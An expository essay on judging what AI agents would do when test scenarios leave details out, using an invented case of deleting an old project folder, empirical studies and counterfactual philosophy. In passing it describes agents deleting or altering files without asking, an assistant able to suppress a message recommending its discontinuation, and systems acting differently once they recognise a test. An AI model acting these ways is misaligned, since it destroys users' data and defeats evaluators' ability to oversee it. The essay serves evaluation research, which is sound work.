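# Judging what an AI system would do when the test scenario leaves details out

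## What a test scenario states and what it leaves out

Developers, government institutes and academic groups often test AI systems by describing a situation, putting the system into it and watching what it does. The description may be a single paragraph or a whole simulated office with files, an inbox and working software. Evaluators use the system's behaviour to draw a conclusion about what it would do, such as whether it would delete a customer's data or hide a mistake from a supervisor. The text, files and tools that present the situation make up the scenario. No scenario describes its situation completely, and a scenario is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that could affect the system's behaviour. Almost any detail could matter to some system, so nearly all scenarios are underspecified to some degree. How much this weakens the conclusion depends on which details are missing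 and on how the system, and then the evaluator, handles the gaps.

### The system under test

Most systems that evaluators now test this way are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Its input is called the prompt. One part of the prompt, the system prompt, usually comes from the company that deploys the model rather than the user, and it sets out the model's job and standing rules. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Evaluators often read this reasoning, called the chain of thought, for clues to why a model did what it did.

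A language model alone can only write. An agent is a language model with tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The model receives descriptions of the tools it may use, such as a file editor or a command line. It writes a structured request to use one of them, a separate program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. The paper calls the separate program a harness. Scaffold is a more general term for all the software that gives a model tools, memory and a stream of inputs. Since an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the scaffold, a finding about a model strictly applies only to that model in a particular scaffold.

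What a system does also depends partly on chance. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early on can lead to a different act at the end, so the system may delete a file in one run of a scenario and ask a question in the next. Evaluators can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely piece (a setting called temperature 0), but many deployed systems keep the randomness. One scenario therefore yields a rate rather than a single answer. If a system deletes a file in 30 of 100 runs, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%.

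Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every task in *AM-Bench*, a benchmark of incompletely described computer tasks, three times with the same wording, model and scaffold. One of the models they tested, deepseek-v4-flash, succeeded at least once in 39.9% of these triples and all three times in 11.0%. In nearly three in ten triples, therefore, a single run could have shown either success or failure.

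Evaluators also distinguish capability from propensity. A capability is something a system can do, and a test of it tries to elicit the system's best performance. A propensity is what the system tends to do. A model that can write a convincing threatening letter may refuse nearly every request for one. Most of the scenarios discussed here concern propensity, in particular for unsanctioned behaviour, which means actions the system takes on its own that violate norms or the intentions of the people it works for. In *Propensity Inference*, a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built eleven settings that give a model an opportunity to behave this way. In one of them, an assistant sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They avoid calling such behaviour "misaligned"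 because the word suggests that the model's values differ from human ones, and their observations often permit other explanations.

### An invented case: the old project folder

The running example is an invented case in which an architecture firm uses an agent to manage its files. The system prompt makes the agent responsible for keeping the shared drive in working order. One afternoon, an employee tells the agent that the drive is nearly full and asks it to free up some space before the evening. The agent lists the contents and finds a 200-gigabyte folder from a project that ended four years ago. Would it delete the folder without asking anyone?

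The scenario leaves out whether the folder is backed up, whose it is, and whether anyone can reach that person. Its wording allows a reader to assume there is a nightly backup and consider deletion a minor matter, or to assume the folder holds the only copy of drawings the firm is legally required to keep and find deletion alarming.

An enrichment of a scenario is a version that adds details consistent with the original. Adding "A nightly backup covers the whole drive" gives one enrichment, and adding "The drive holds the only copy, and the owner sits at the next desk" gives another. The rate of deletion on the original text could differ greatly from the rate on either enrichment, so it matters whether a judgement is robust, meaning that it stays true across the enrichments the evaluator intends it to cover.

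Real cases like this one exist. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and deletion accounted for 39% of the operations involved. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data. These figures don't show how often agents delete files, because people report harmful incidents and not uneventful sessions. They do show that the seriousness of a deletion depends on whether there is a backup, which the invented case doesn't mention.

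### What scenarios omit

The backup is a missing fact. Other omissions are different in kind, and it helps to distinguish them because fixing them requires different additions.

| Kind of omission | What the folder scenario leaves open | A detail that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether a backup exists, whether anyone still opens the folder | A log of last night's backup |
| Priorities among instructions | Whether freeing space outranks keeping the drive in order | A rule that project records come before disk space |
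| Permissions | Whether the agent may delete folders that belong to others | A rule that the owner approves every deletion |
| Consequences of the act | What happens if the folder goes, or if the disk stays full | A deadline tonight that a full disk would ruin |
| Earlier history | What passed between the agent and the staff before today | A complaint last month about needless questions |
| Whether the situation is real | Whether the firm and its folder exist at all | A directory with the name "test_env" |

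Researchers who study incomplete instructions have drawn up similar lists. *LHAW* (2026) distinguishes missing goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on 33 agent tasks in which leaving out certain information made agents fail or diverge. Without information about the expected output, agents produced work that was correct on some interpretation but did not fully meet the user's needs. Without context, they systematically made wrong assumptions. If agents make the same wrong assumption in every run, averaging over more runs will not remove the error.

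Lists of this sort come from research on whether agents finish their tasks. They offer less on history and the reality of the situation, which can be decisive for propensity. *LHAW*'s categories, for example, would not lead an evaluator to ask what the agent's memory held before the test began. *The Memory Trap* (2026) focuses on this earlier memory. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete a small file of notes, the agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to just handle the matter. The agent then saves a note that the user "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts". In a later task, the agent is asked to cancel an appointment that appears to be a duplicate, and it could check the underlying records first. If it skipped the check, the request alone would not explain why. An agent that has worked in an office for a month will have accumulated some history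 of this kind, which an evaluator leaves out by starting every test with an empty memory.

A system may recognise that it is probably in a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result. A scenario almost never establishes whether the situation is real, and an explicit assurance that it is real might itself suggest a test.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, implausibility and a second technical sense

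Underspecification is easily confused with ambiguity. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) follows linguists in distinguishing the two. "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" is ambiguous, because either Andrei used the telescope or the bag contained it. "Don't spend too much" has one reading but leaves open what one should not spend. Every ambiguous sentence is underspecified, since something outside the sentence has to settle the reading, but not every underspecified sentence is ambiguous. Had the employee written "delete the old project folder", the phrase could mean an old folder of a current project or the folder of an old project, and better wording would fix that. But someone would have to add a sentence to supply the missing information about the backup.

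In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents succeeded less often when information was missing from a task description than when it was ambiguous. For each task, the researchers wrote one version with an ambiguous goal and one with no goal, and did the same for the context and the constraints. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the full description, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. The figures for ambiguous and missing information were 27.8% and 19.4% for context, and 33.7% and zero for constraints, though the zero needs careful reading for reasons given below.

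A word is vague when it has borderline cases. A folder that nobody has opened for ten years is old and one from last week is not, but there is no sharp line between them. A scenario can make the vagueness of "old" harmless by giving the folder's date to the minute, and still leave the question of the backup open. Implausibility is a separate fault. An evaluator could state every fact about backups, owners and rules and still produce a situation no one would believe, such as an inbox in which five emails in a row happen to give the agent a motive. The natural way to fix underspecification is to add details, but each added detail is one more thing that can look contrived.

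Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" in a different sense. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, define it as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind for a model and those their training procedure enforces. They describe an experiment with fifty image-recognition models trained by the same procedure on the same data, differing only in the random seed that set the starting point and the order of the training examples. The models performed practically alike on the standard test, but their performance varied on pixelated or blurred images, in some tests by orders of magnitude more than on the standard one. Here the procedure left open which model training would produce, whereas in the folder scenario the model is fixed and the situation is left open. The two problems can occur together, and two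 models that behave identically in the folder scenario may behave differently once the backup is added to the text.

### One gap, filled twice

When a scenario leaves out a detail, the agent still has to act, and it acts as if the detail were settled one way or another. For example, if the scenario doesn't say whether a folder is needed, an agent that deletes the folder treats it as dispensable. The evaluator then has to describe what happened, and most descriptions also fill in the missing detail.

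Suppose that 30 of 100 runs end in deletion. "The agent deleted the folder in 30% of runs" reports only what happened. "In 30% of runs the agent was prepared to destroy the firm's only copy" assumes that there was only one copy and that the agent believed this. If the agent behaves as though the company drive has a nightly backup, as company drives often do, then the evaluator has measured a real tendency but misdescribed it. The same mistake can make a system look more cautious than it is. An agent that leaves the folder alone in all 100 runs may have done so because it treated a folder of that size as one in active use, and it might start deleting the folder if the scenario said that the project had closed for good.

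*AM-Bench* deliberately creates a clear case of such a mismatch. Each of its 48 tasks has a full version and six incomplete ones, which five models attempted in four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in all. The benchmark scored every run against the full version, including restrictions the agent had never seen. In one scheduling task, for example, the request omitted a ban on accessing certain material, but Huang and colleagues still checked whether the agent had respected it. Agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the text included all restrictions and in 4.7% when the relevant ones were missing. They finished the work about as often without those restrictions (77.5% against 77.0%), but none of those finished runs counted as a success.

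Huang and colleagues use the 4.7% figure to measure the effect of a user forgetting to state a rule, and it is sound for that purpose. It would be a bad measure of how willing these agents are to break rules, because they followed nearly all the rules they were given. Still, a sensible agent should infer some restrictions without being told, such as being wary of a stranger's passwords. Part of that 4.7% may therefore reflect poor judgement, but we can't tell how much from the figure alone.

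### How models fill gaps when they answer questions

The evidence indicates that language models seldom make their assumptions explicit, so evaluators usually can't tell directly from a response how the model filled in the details that the scenario left out.

The study by Wildenburg and colleagues, now of historical interest, examined models released between 2019 and 2023. Its dataset, DUST, pairs 2,123 underspecified English sentences with more specific counterparts. The first experiment placed each pair in a short text that labelled one sentence as underspecified and the other as more specified. It compared the probability a model gave the text when the labels were correct with the probability when they were swapped. Guessing would favour the correct text 50% of the time. Mistral 7B favoured it in 74% of cases and Llama 2 in 65%, while the older GPT-2 reached only 53%.

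A second experiment dropped any mention of underspecification. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", the text continued by stating either that Andrei had a telescope or that Danny had one. A model that kept both readings open should make the two continuations about equally probable, and should show a clear preference only after a sentence that allows just one reading. No model's preference was significantly weaker after the underspecified sentences. Wildenburg and colleagues concede that the models may have either settled on one reading where none was given or failed to settle on one where the sentence required it. Nearly all of these models lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions, so the percentages can't be applied to current systems. The result is still a reason for caution about method, because a model that can pick out an incomplete sentence when a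 prompt draws attention to the incompleteness may otherwise process it like a complete one.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how five recent models with publicly available weights handle questions with missing details. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same. The models asked for clarification, or in some cases declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, with little difference between models. They answered in the other 471 cases, but only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated which person or thing the model had assumed or noted that context was missing.

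The silent guesses were less accurate than ordinary answers, with errors rising from 39.1% of attempted answers on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Hedging was not a reliable sign of a guess. A hedge such as "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost half of the guesses matched the answer key. Some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer considerably, and in others the model presumably guessed the familiar case. A model and an evaluator can therefore assume the same missing detail, so a correct answer does not prove that the question was complete.

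The 5.7% figure may be too low, because Sadi and colleagues found these answers by searching for fixed strings of text, which will miss unusual phrasings. Their system prompt also asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have led models to leave out the sentence naming their assumption. They ran every model at temperature 0, with reasoning switched off or at the lowest available setting. A longer chain of thought might have stated more assumptions, though only someone who read it would see them.

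### From answers to actions

In the folder scenario, if the agent deletes the folder without mentioning backups in its messages, that silence doesn't show whether it treated the folder as the only copy or as backed up. Models usually fill in missing details without saying so, at least in short answers. But this evidence doesn't justify expecting agents to guess two times out of three. A model given a question and no tools can only answer, ask or decline, while an agent can also look for a backup, move the folder instead of deleting it, or begin with files that nobody could miss.

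For agents there is separate evidence, and some of it comes close to the running example. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave five combinations of model and scaffold a set of routine maintenance jobs, many of them deletions and clean-ups, with confirmation prompts switched off. Each of 69 jobs came in 32 wordings, which varied how clearly the request named the action, how uniquely it named the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to others and be irreversible. The files and tools stayed the same throughout. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the combination, it touched the wrong object or did more than the job required. (As a share of all runs this is 27.0% to 46.3%, because agents often did not act.)

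How clearly the request identified the object made the largest difference. When the request named it fully, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted produced only the intended change. With the loosest wording, such as "the old one", 8.6% did, and in the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate from the surroundings and proceeded. The stakes made little difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would not. They asked for clarification more often as the object became less certain, but not as intentions became vaguer or the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent a definite question to ask, whereas danger does not. If that is right, an agent in the architecture firm would be more likely to ask which folder to delete than whether a copy exists. The scoring in this study, too, is based on one intended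 safe action per job, so some of the "wrong" objects were wrong only by a standard the agent had to guess.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends on the model, the scaffold and the training. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in one scaffold and 10.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to seek clarification asked for it on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in its test set. An evaluator who writes that an agent "deleted the folder without asking" should therefore check that the scaffold gave the agent a convenient way to ask and somebody to answer.

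Agents also fill gaps by investigating. Huang and colleagues found that agents with unclear or missing context processed on average 66,600 more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) than agents with the full description, and they think the search for the right data source is one plausible reason. But an agent in a test can find only what the evaluators have put there. Suppose the agent in the architecture firm searches the drive for a backup log. If nobody thought to create one, the agent finds nothing and continues with a detail that no one meant to include, namely that the firm apparently has no backup.

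## What it means to say that a system would do something

"In this situation the agent would delete the folder" means that if the situation arose, the agent would delete the folder. Philosophers call such conditionals counterfactuals, even when the situation may well arise one day. David Lewis opened his 1973 book on them with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, quotes his explanation that the claim is about possible states of affairs where kangaroos have no tails and everything else is as much like our world as that allows. A tailless kangaroo on crutches might stay upright, but it is too unlike our kangaroos to count. The evaluator's sentence needs a similar explanation of which cases count, because many cases fit "this situation" and the agent may not act the same way in all of them.

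### Five readings of one set of runs

Suppose an evaluator runs the folder scenario 100 times in its original wording and 100 times in each of four versions that fill in missing details. The numbers are invented, and sampling error can be ignored for now.

| Version of the scenario | Runs ending in deletion |
|---|---|
| Original text | 30 |
| Backup exists, owner has left the firm | 62 |
| Backup exists, owner sits at the next desk | 40 |
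| Only copy, owner has left the firm | 14 |
| Only copy, owner sits at the next desk | 2 |

The evaluator wants to claim that the agent would usually leave the folder alone, where "usually" means in more than half of runs.

This is true as a claim about the exact text, since the agent left the folder alone in 70 out of 100 runs. This reading requires no opinion about backups, but it is narrow, because no real firm will ever give the agent exactly this text and nothing else.

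The claim could also be about the average deletion rate over ways of completing the text, weighted by how likely each is. If the evaluator thinks that 80% of such drives have a backup and that half of the owners have left, independently of each other, the average is 0.4 × 62 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.1 × 2, or 42.4%, and the claim is true. A colleague who puts the two figures at 95% and 80% gets 55.3% from the same runs and rejects the claim. Neither average equals the 30% on the original text, and neither has to, because a text that doesn't mention backups is a separate input with its own deletion rate. This reading fits the view in *Counterfactuals* (Edgington, 2008) that a conditional judgement is a judgement about the consequent under a supposition and should not be taken for a plain statement of fact.

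The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out the most popular theory among philosophers, on which a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which its antecedent holds. If the evaluator has in mind a particular firm that has a backup and whose folder owner has left, the closest case is the one with 62 deletions, and the claim is false. Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed the theory at about the same time, but Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, whereas Lewis allowed ties. Suppose that the backup is certain and the two possibilities about the owner are equally close. On Lewis's version, the claims that the agent would usually delete the folder and that it would usually leave it are then both false. On Stalnaker's, one of them is true, but it is indeterminate which.

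Which case counts as closest depends on the purpose of the conversation. In Quine's example, someone discussing Caesar's ruthlessness might say that he would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command during the Korean War, while someone discussing his weapons might say that he would have used catapults. The closest case also isn't always the one in which the least happens. Kit Fine pointed out that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, a world where the wiring failed would resemble ours far more than a world after a nuclear war, yet we don't conclude that the wiring would have failed. An evaluator who relies on the closest case therefore has to say which real setting it should be close to, and in what respects.

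A stricter evaluator would require the claim to hold for every admissible way of filling in the missing details. The claim fails this requirement because the agent deleted the folder in 62 runs of one version. A weaker claim, that the agent would delete the folder in fewer than two-thirds of runs, holds in all four versions. A judgement is robust when it meets this stricter requirement.

Finally, the claim might describe a disposition, a tendency to leave such folders alone when other things are equal. We can't test this claim against the table until we specify which other things must be equal. If news of a backup counts as a disturbance, the rows without such news show that the agent has this tendency. If the warning about an only copy counts as the disturbance, the rows without that warning show 62 and 40, which support opposite conclusions.

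### How one more detail reverses a true conditional

Lewis used series of conditionals, now called Sobel sequences after Howard Sobel, to show that a longer antecedent can flip the verdict again and again. Here is one for a different agent, bolder than the one in the table:

1. If someone asked the agent to free up space, it would delete the folder.
2. If someone asked and the folder were the only copy, it would leave the folder alone.
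3. If someone asked, the folder were the only copy and its owner had ordered its removal that morning, it would delete the folder.

All three statements can be true together. With A for the request, B for the only copy, D for the owner's order, C for deletion and ">" for the counterfactual "if", they are A > C, (A ∧ B) > ¬C and (A ∧ B ∧ D) > C. The step from A > C to (A ∧ B) > C is called strengthening the antecedent, and it is invalid on the closest-case theory. In the closest worlds with a request, the folder has a backup. Worlds where the folder is the only copy are further from our own, and the agent may behave differently in them. Many additions are harmless. For example, a switch that would turn on the light would still do so if someone painted it red. But the evaluator can't identify the harmless additions by logic alone.

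Some philosophers deny that strengthening ever fails. They treat a counterfactual as a strict conditional, which is true only if the consequent holds in every world under consideration where the antecedent does. Their best evidence is Irene Heim's observation that the order of statements matters. Someone who has just said "if the folder were the only copy, the agent would leave it alone" can't comfortably add "if someone asked it to free up space, it would delete the folder". On the strict account, mentioning the only copy brings that possibility under consideration, which makes the second statement false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as ongoing.

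An evaluator can make either kind of claim without waiting for the outcome. If a claim covers every admissible enrichment, meaning every permitted way of filling in the missing details, no detail from within the declared set can overturn it. A claim about only the closest case is easier to establish, but it can fail when a reader asks about a missing detail, such as "What if it was the only copy?"

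Unlike the kangaroos, an AI agent can read the details an evaluator adds to the scenario, and reading them can change what it does. On the closest-case theory, supposing a detail that already holds in the closest cases leaves the verdict as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* calls this limited antecedent strengthening. If the firm has a nightly backup anyway, supposing that it has one changes nothing. But writing "A nightly backup covers the whole drive" into the prompt may change a great deal, because it both settles the fact and tells the agent about it. An evaluator who wants to settle the fact without announcing it would have to put the backup log somewhere on the simulated drive, where the agent may or may not look.

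### Would, when the outcome is partly chance

Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. How likely is it that the coin would have landed heads if flipped? Most people answer 50%, but a theory that allows this answer is surprisingly hard to find. On the strict account the answer ought to be zero, since we can be certain that a flip doesn't guarantee heads. Alan Hájek goes further and holds that a counterfactual is true only if the chance of its consequent, given the antecedent, would be 1. He accepts that this makes most ordinary counterfactuals false. By the same standard, nearly every unqualified statement about what a randomly sampling model would do would be false.

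For Hannes Leitgeb, "the agent would do X" is true if the chance of X in the situation described is high enough. On this account, several "would" statements can each be true while the statement that combines them is false. Suppose the threshold is 90% and an agent has a 95% chance of sparing each of ten old folders, independently of the rest. For each folder, it is true that the agent would spare it, but it is false that the agent would spare all ten, because the chance of that is only about 60%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by including the probability in what the agent is said to do, as in "in this situation, the agent would delete the folder with a probability of 30%."

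That works for rates, but it doesn't yet tell us how to answer a question about a single run, such as whether the agent that left the folder alone on Tuesday would have deleted it if the text had mentioned a backup. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) defends the obvious answer, which he calls the simple semantics. We run the model again on the changed prompt and take the distribution of outputs as the distribution of what might have happened. He argues that every piece of text a model produces depends on the whole prompt before it, so once the prompt is different, the original run carries no information about how the random draws would have gone.

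Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. independently developed the rival method, which keeps the random numbers from the original run. For each candidate v for the next piece of text, the software draws a random number U(v) from a fixed Gumbel distribution, then picks the candidate with the largest log P(v) + U(v), where P(v) is the model's probability for v. This selects each candidate with probability exactly P(v). To find out what would have happened with a different prompt, one changes the prompt, which changes P, and reuses the stored U.

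The difference is easy to see if the agent's only choice is whether to delete a folder or leave it alone. Suppose the probability of deletion is 30% on the original text and 62% once the text mentions a backup and a departed owner. In 100 runs on the original text, the agent would leave the folder alone in 70. On the simple semantics, each of those 70 runs had a 62% chance of ending in deletion under the richer text. With the noise held fixed, the 30 runs that ended in deletion would do so again, so only 32 of the 70 others, or about 46%, would change to deletion. Both methods give an overall deletion rate of 62% under the richer text.

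Ordinary speech gives some support to holding luck fixed. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin comes up heads, a friend may tell you that you would have won, and nobody replies that the coin might have landed differently if you had bet. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that configures a simulated mobile network. The method replays an episode under a changed request, keeping the agent's sampling noise and using an estimate of the network's own random conditions. The replay predicted the "true" counterfactual data rates with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for an independent rerun on the emulated network itself. But the true rates came from rerunning that network with the same random seed, so the comparison assumes that seeds should be held fixed. This is reasonable for the network, since the traffic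 on a given afternoon doesn't depend on how an operator words a request, but the case for holding the model's own sampling noise fixed is weaker.

Beckers gives two reasons for thinking so. First, if the sampler takes its seed from the clock, the result of a literal replay may depend on when the model ran, which is irrelevant to the question of what the model would do. Second, the observed rates are consistent with more than one way of building the sampler. In the folder example, samplers that all produce rates of 30% and 62% could put the disputed figure anywhere from 46% to 89%. The Gumbel method also favours outcomes near the one that occurred. If a model is equally likely to pick any number from 1 to 1,000 under both prompts and picked 1 under one of them, fixed noise makes it certain that it would have picked 1 under the other.

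The simple semantics seems right for claims about propensity, and it is the only one available for most commercial models because their makers don't expose the sampler. Reusing the sampler's noise can still help evaluators compare two models or two prompts with fewer runs. But evaluators should not write "this run would have ended in deletion" unless they can say what is being held fixed.

### Tendencies that the test hides or alters

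The simplest account defines a disposition as a counterfactual, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. If this account were right, evaluators could infer dispositions directly from their test runs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists counterexamples. A fragile glass in packing material wouldn't break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it mimics a fragile one if someone who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears it struck.

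In the architecture firm, a scaffold that blocks every deletion until a human confirms it would mask an agent's tendency to delete. A scaffold whose own clean-up script empties the largest folder as soon as the agent lists the drive would make a cautious agent look reckless.

A test can also remove the disposition it is meant to detect. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) discusses C. B. Martin's discovery that a disposition can be such that it "would straight away vanish if put to the test". Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and stands ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass is fragile, yet it would not break if struck. If a system tended to delete folders but lost that tendency whenever it recognised a test, the tendency would also be finkish, and no number of tests that the system recognised would reveal it.

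Lewis also answers the objection that if the disposition is still present when the blow arrives, the glass should break. He replies that dispositions often take time to work, as when charge or tiny cracks build up, and the process can begin and then stop partway. The disposition to begin the process is not finkish. An agent's session may likewise run to hundreds of steps, so an evaluator can look for runs in which the agent selected the folder and wrote the delete command before something made it stop. A score that counts only completed deletions would miss these runs.

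Lewis argues that the sorcerer's glass is fragile because it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses from the same production line, and exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Language models meet this condition, since the same trained model runs in the test and in the office. But the argument covers only the model, and the agent also includes a scaffold, which may be quite different in the two settings. Philosophers who want to keep the simple account, including Sungho Choi, prefer to state the conditions explicitly. On their view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not when struck with the packing in place. Evaluators would do well to state conditions too, whichever theory of dispositions is right. A description such as "disposed to delete when asked to free up space, with no confirmation step and no sign of a test"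 is clumsy, but another evaluator can check it.

### Stories that readers fill in differently

Philosophers dealt with underspecified scenarios long before anyone tested a language model. In 1963 Edmund Gettier set out to refute the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his stories, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is justified and true, but nearly everyone agrees that it isn't knowledge.

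But the story is short, and a reader can fill in the missing details in a way that makes the verdict false. Suppose a trustworthy secretary had also told Smith that every candidate was carrying ten coins, and Smith had drawn the same conclusion from that. The text doesn't rule this out, and in this version Smith does know. Philosophers call such a version a deviant realisation. It shows that the verdict must be something other than "necessarily, anyone who fits the story lacks knowledge".

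Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), takes the verdict on Gettier's story to be the counterfactual that if someone fitted the story, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge. The secretary doesn't make this false, because worlds that contain her are further from the actual world. The main objection is that the verdict's truth then depends on accidental facts. If, unknown to us, some real person fits Gettier's text in the deviant way, the closest case is deviant and the counterfactual is false, yet we would hardly say that we had misjudged the story.

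Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis replied in 2009, in *Thought-Experiment Intuitions and Truth in Fiction*, that we read Gettier's text as we read any fiction. Readers assume that a fictional detective has kidneys even if the story never mentions them, and they likewise assume that no secretary has spoken to Smith. On this view, the verdict is a necessary truth after all, but about the story as the reader fills it in. One objection is that it is often unclear what is true in a story beyond what the text states, and competent readers disagree. Another is that Lewis's own theory of fiction explains such truths by what would be the case if the story were told as known fact, so using his theory would reintroduce the counterfactual.

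Anna-Sara Malmgren, in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements* (2011), defends a weaker reading, on which the verdict is only that someone could fit the story and have a justified true belief without knowledge. A single possible case is enough to refute a definition. The usual objection is that this is too weak to be what we judge, since it would be true even if Smith had knowledge when the story's missing details were filled in naturally and lacked it only when they were filled in some bizarre way.

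Malmgren's proposal has one use for a system that can be run many times. A single run in which the agent destroys the only copy of something refutes the claim that it never would. Otherwise the proposal helps little, because a sampling model gives some probability, however small, to almost any output, so "it could happen" is nearly always true. Williamson's proposal carries over as the closest-case reading. Its dependence on actual circumstances counted against it in philosophy but is close to a virtue here, because a claim about what an agent would do in a firm ought to depend on what that firm is actually like.

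The appeal to fiction needs the most adjustment. The reader of Gettier's story both fills in the missing details and gives the verdict, but in a test the evaluator and the system may fill them in differently. However, an evaluator who suspects a deviant way of filling in the details can write those details into the scenario and run the system again, whereas Gettier's readers could only imagine the result.

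### The evaluator's argument

With these distinctions the evaluator's reasoning can be written out:

1. In repeated runs on this text, the system did B at a certain rate.
2. The text fixes the situation, up to the completions it leaves open.
3. The system's behaviour varies little across those completions.
4. Therefore, in this situation, the system would do B.

The observed rate is the most certain part, but it describes a model together with its scaffold, and it depends on what someone decides to count as B. For example, someone has to decide whether an agent has deleted a folder if it moves the folder to a recycle bin that empties itself after 30 days. The rate is also subject to sampling error, and the scaffold may have masked or mimicked the behaviour.

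The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an agent that treats the whole office scenario as a test isn't responding to any of the completions the evaluator had in mind. The evaluator also chooses which completions to admit, and can make the third premise true by excluding those that would make it false.

The conclusion depends mostly on that third premise, and the runs on the original text provide no evidence for it. Suppose again that 30 of 100 runs end in deletion. The agent may delete the folder about 30% of the time whether or not there is a backup. Or it may assume there is a backup in 30 runs and always delete in those, and assume there is none in the other 70 and never delete. In that case, a text that convincingly settled the question would move the rate to 100% or zero. Since both agents produce the same 30 deletions, more runs of the same text, scored only for deletion,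 can't distinguish them. The evaluator has to run the enrichments, and can only ever run some of them.

Even if we grant all three premises, they support only a weaker conclusion, that in every admissible completion the system would do B about as often as it did on the text. If that rate is 98%, few people would object to saying simply that the system would do B. If it is 30%, neither "the agent would delete the folder" nor its denial follows on any of the readings.

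## When a judgement survives added detail

An evaluator who has run several enrichments of a scenario needs a rule for turning their rates into one verdict. The evaluator first declares the set of admissible enrichments, which are the versions the claim has to cover. Each enrichment i gets a weight wᵢ, the share of the covered cases it represents, and the weights add up to 1. The runs give a rate rᵢ, the probability that the system shows the behaviour in that version. The evaluator can then compute a weighted average, w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ, and a range from the lowest rate to the highest. If the behaviour is harmful, the highest rate is the worst case. A judgement about the rate is robust when it is true of every rᵢ in the declared set, whatever the weights.

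Here are new invented rates for the old project folder. They count only runs in which the agent deletes the folder without asking anyone.

| | Owner reachable | Owner unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 10% | 60% |
| No backup | 2% | 5% |

If the four cases are equally common, the agent does this in 19.25% of runs on average, so the judgement "in fewer than a fifth of runs" is true on average. It isn't robust, because the rate is 60% when the firm has a backup and the folder's owner is on a long flight. The strongest claim that holds in all four cases is "in at most 60% of runs". The evaluator can make stronger claims about fewer cases. The rate is at most 10% wherever the owner is reachable and at most 5% wherever there is no backup, which is useful to a firm that knows which case it is in.

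### Which edits count as added detail

Unlike an enrichment, a paraphrase adds no information. If the employee writes "please clear some room on the drive by tonight", the agent has the same information as before, so any change in its behaviour comes from the wording.

Such changes can be large. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of self-directed agents in simulated public services, reworded its prompts without changing their meaning. In the governance scenario, Llama-3.1-8B produced files in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 80% to 100% under two rewordings. Each of the new figures rests on only about ten runs, because the study split 80 runs across two models and four rewordings. A coarser description of the models' behaviour held under every wording. Llama kept producing files and never stopped on its own, while Qwen2.5-7B wrote none and kept rereading what was already there.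 *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put 138 scenarios to 15 models in nine question variants each. In all but 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible judgements at least once across the nine variants. A single differing answer was enough to count, and some variants added a negation, but reversing the order of the answer choices alone also changed the results.

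Some rewordings of a prompt change what it measures. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompt variants as measuring the same thing only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring.

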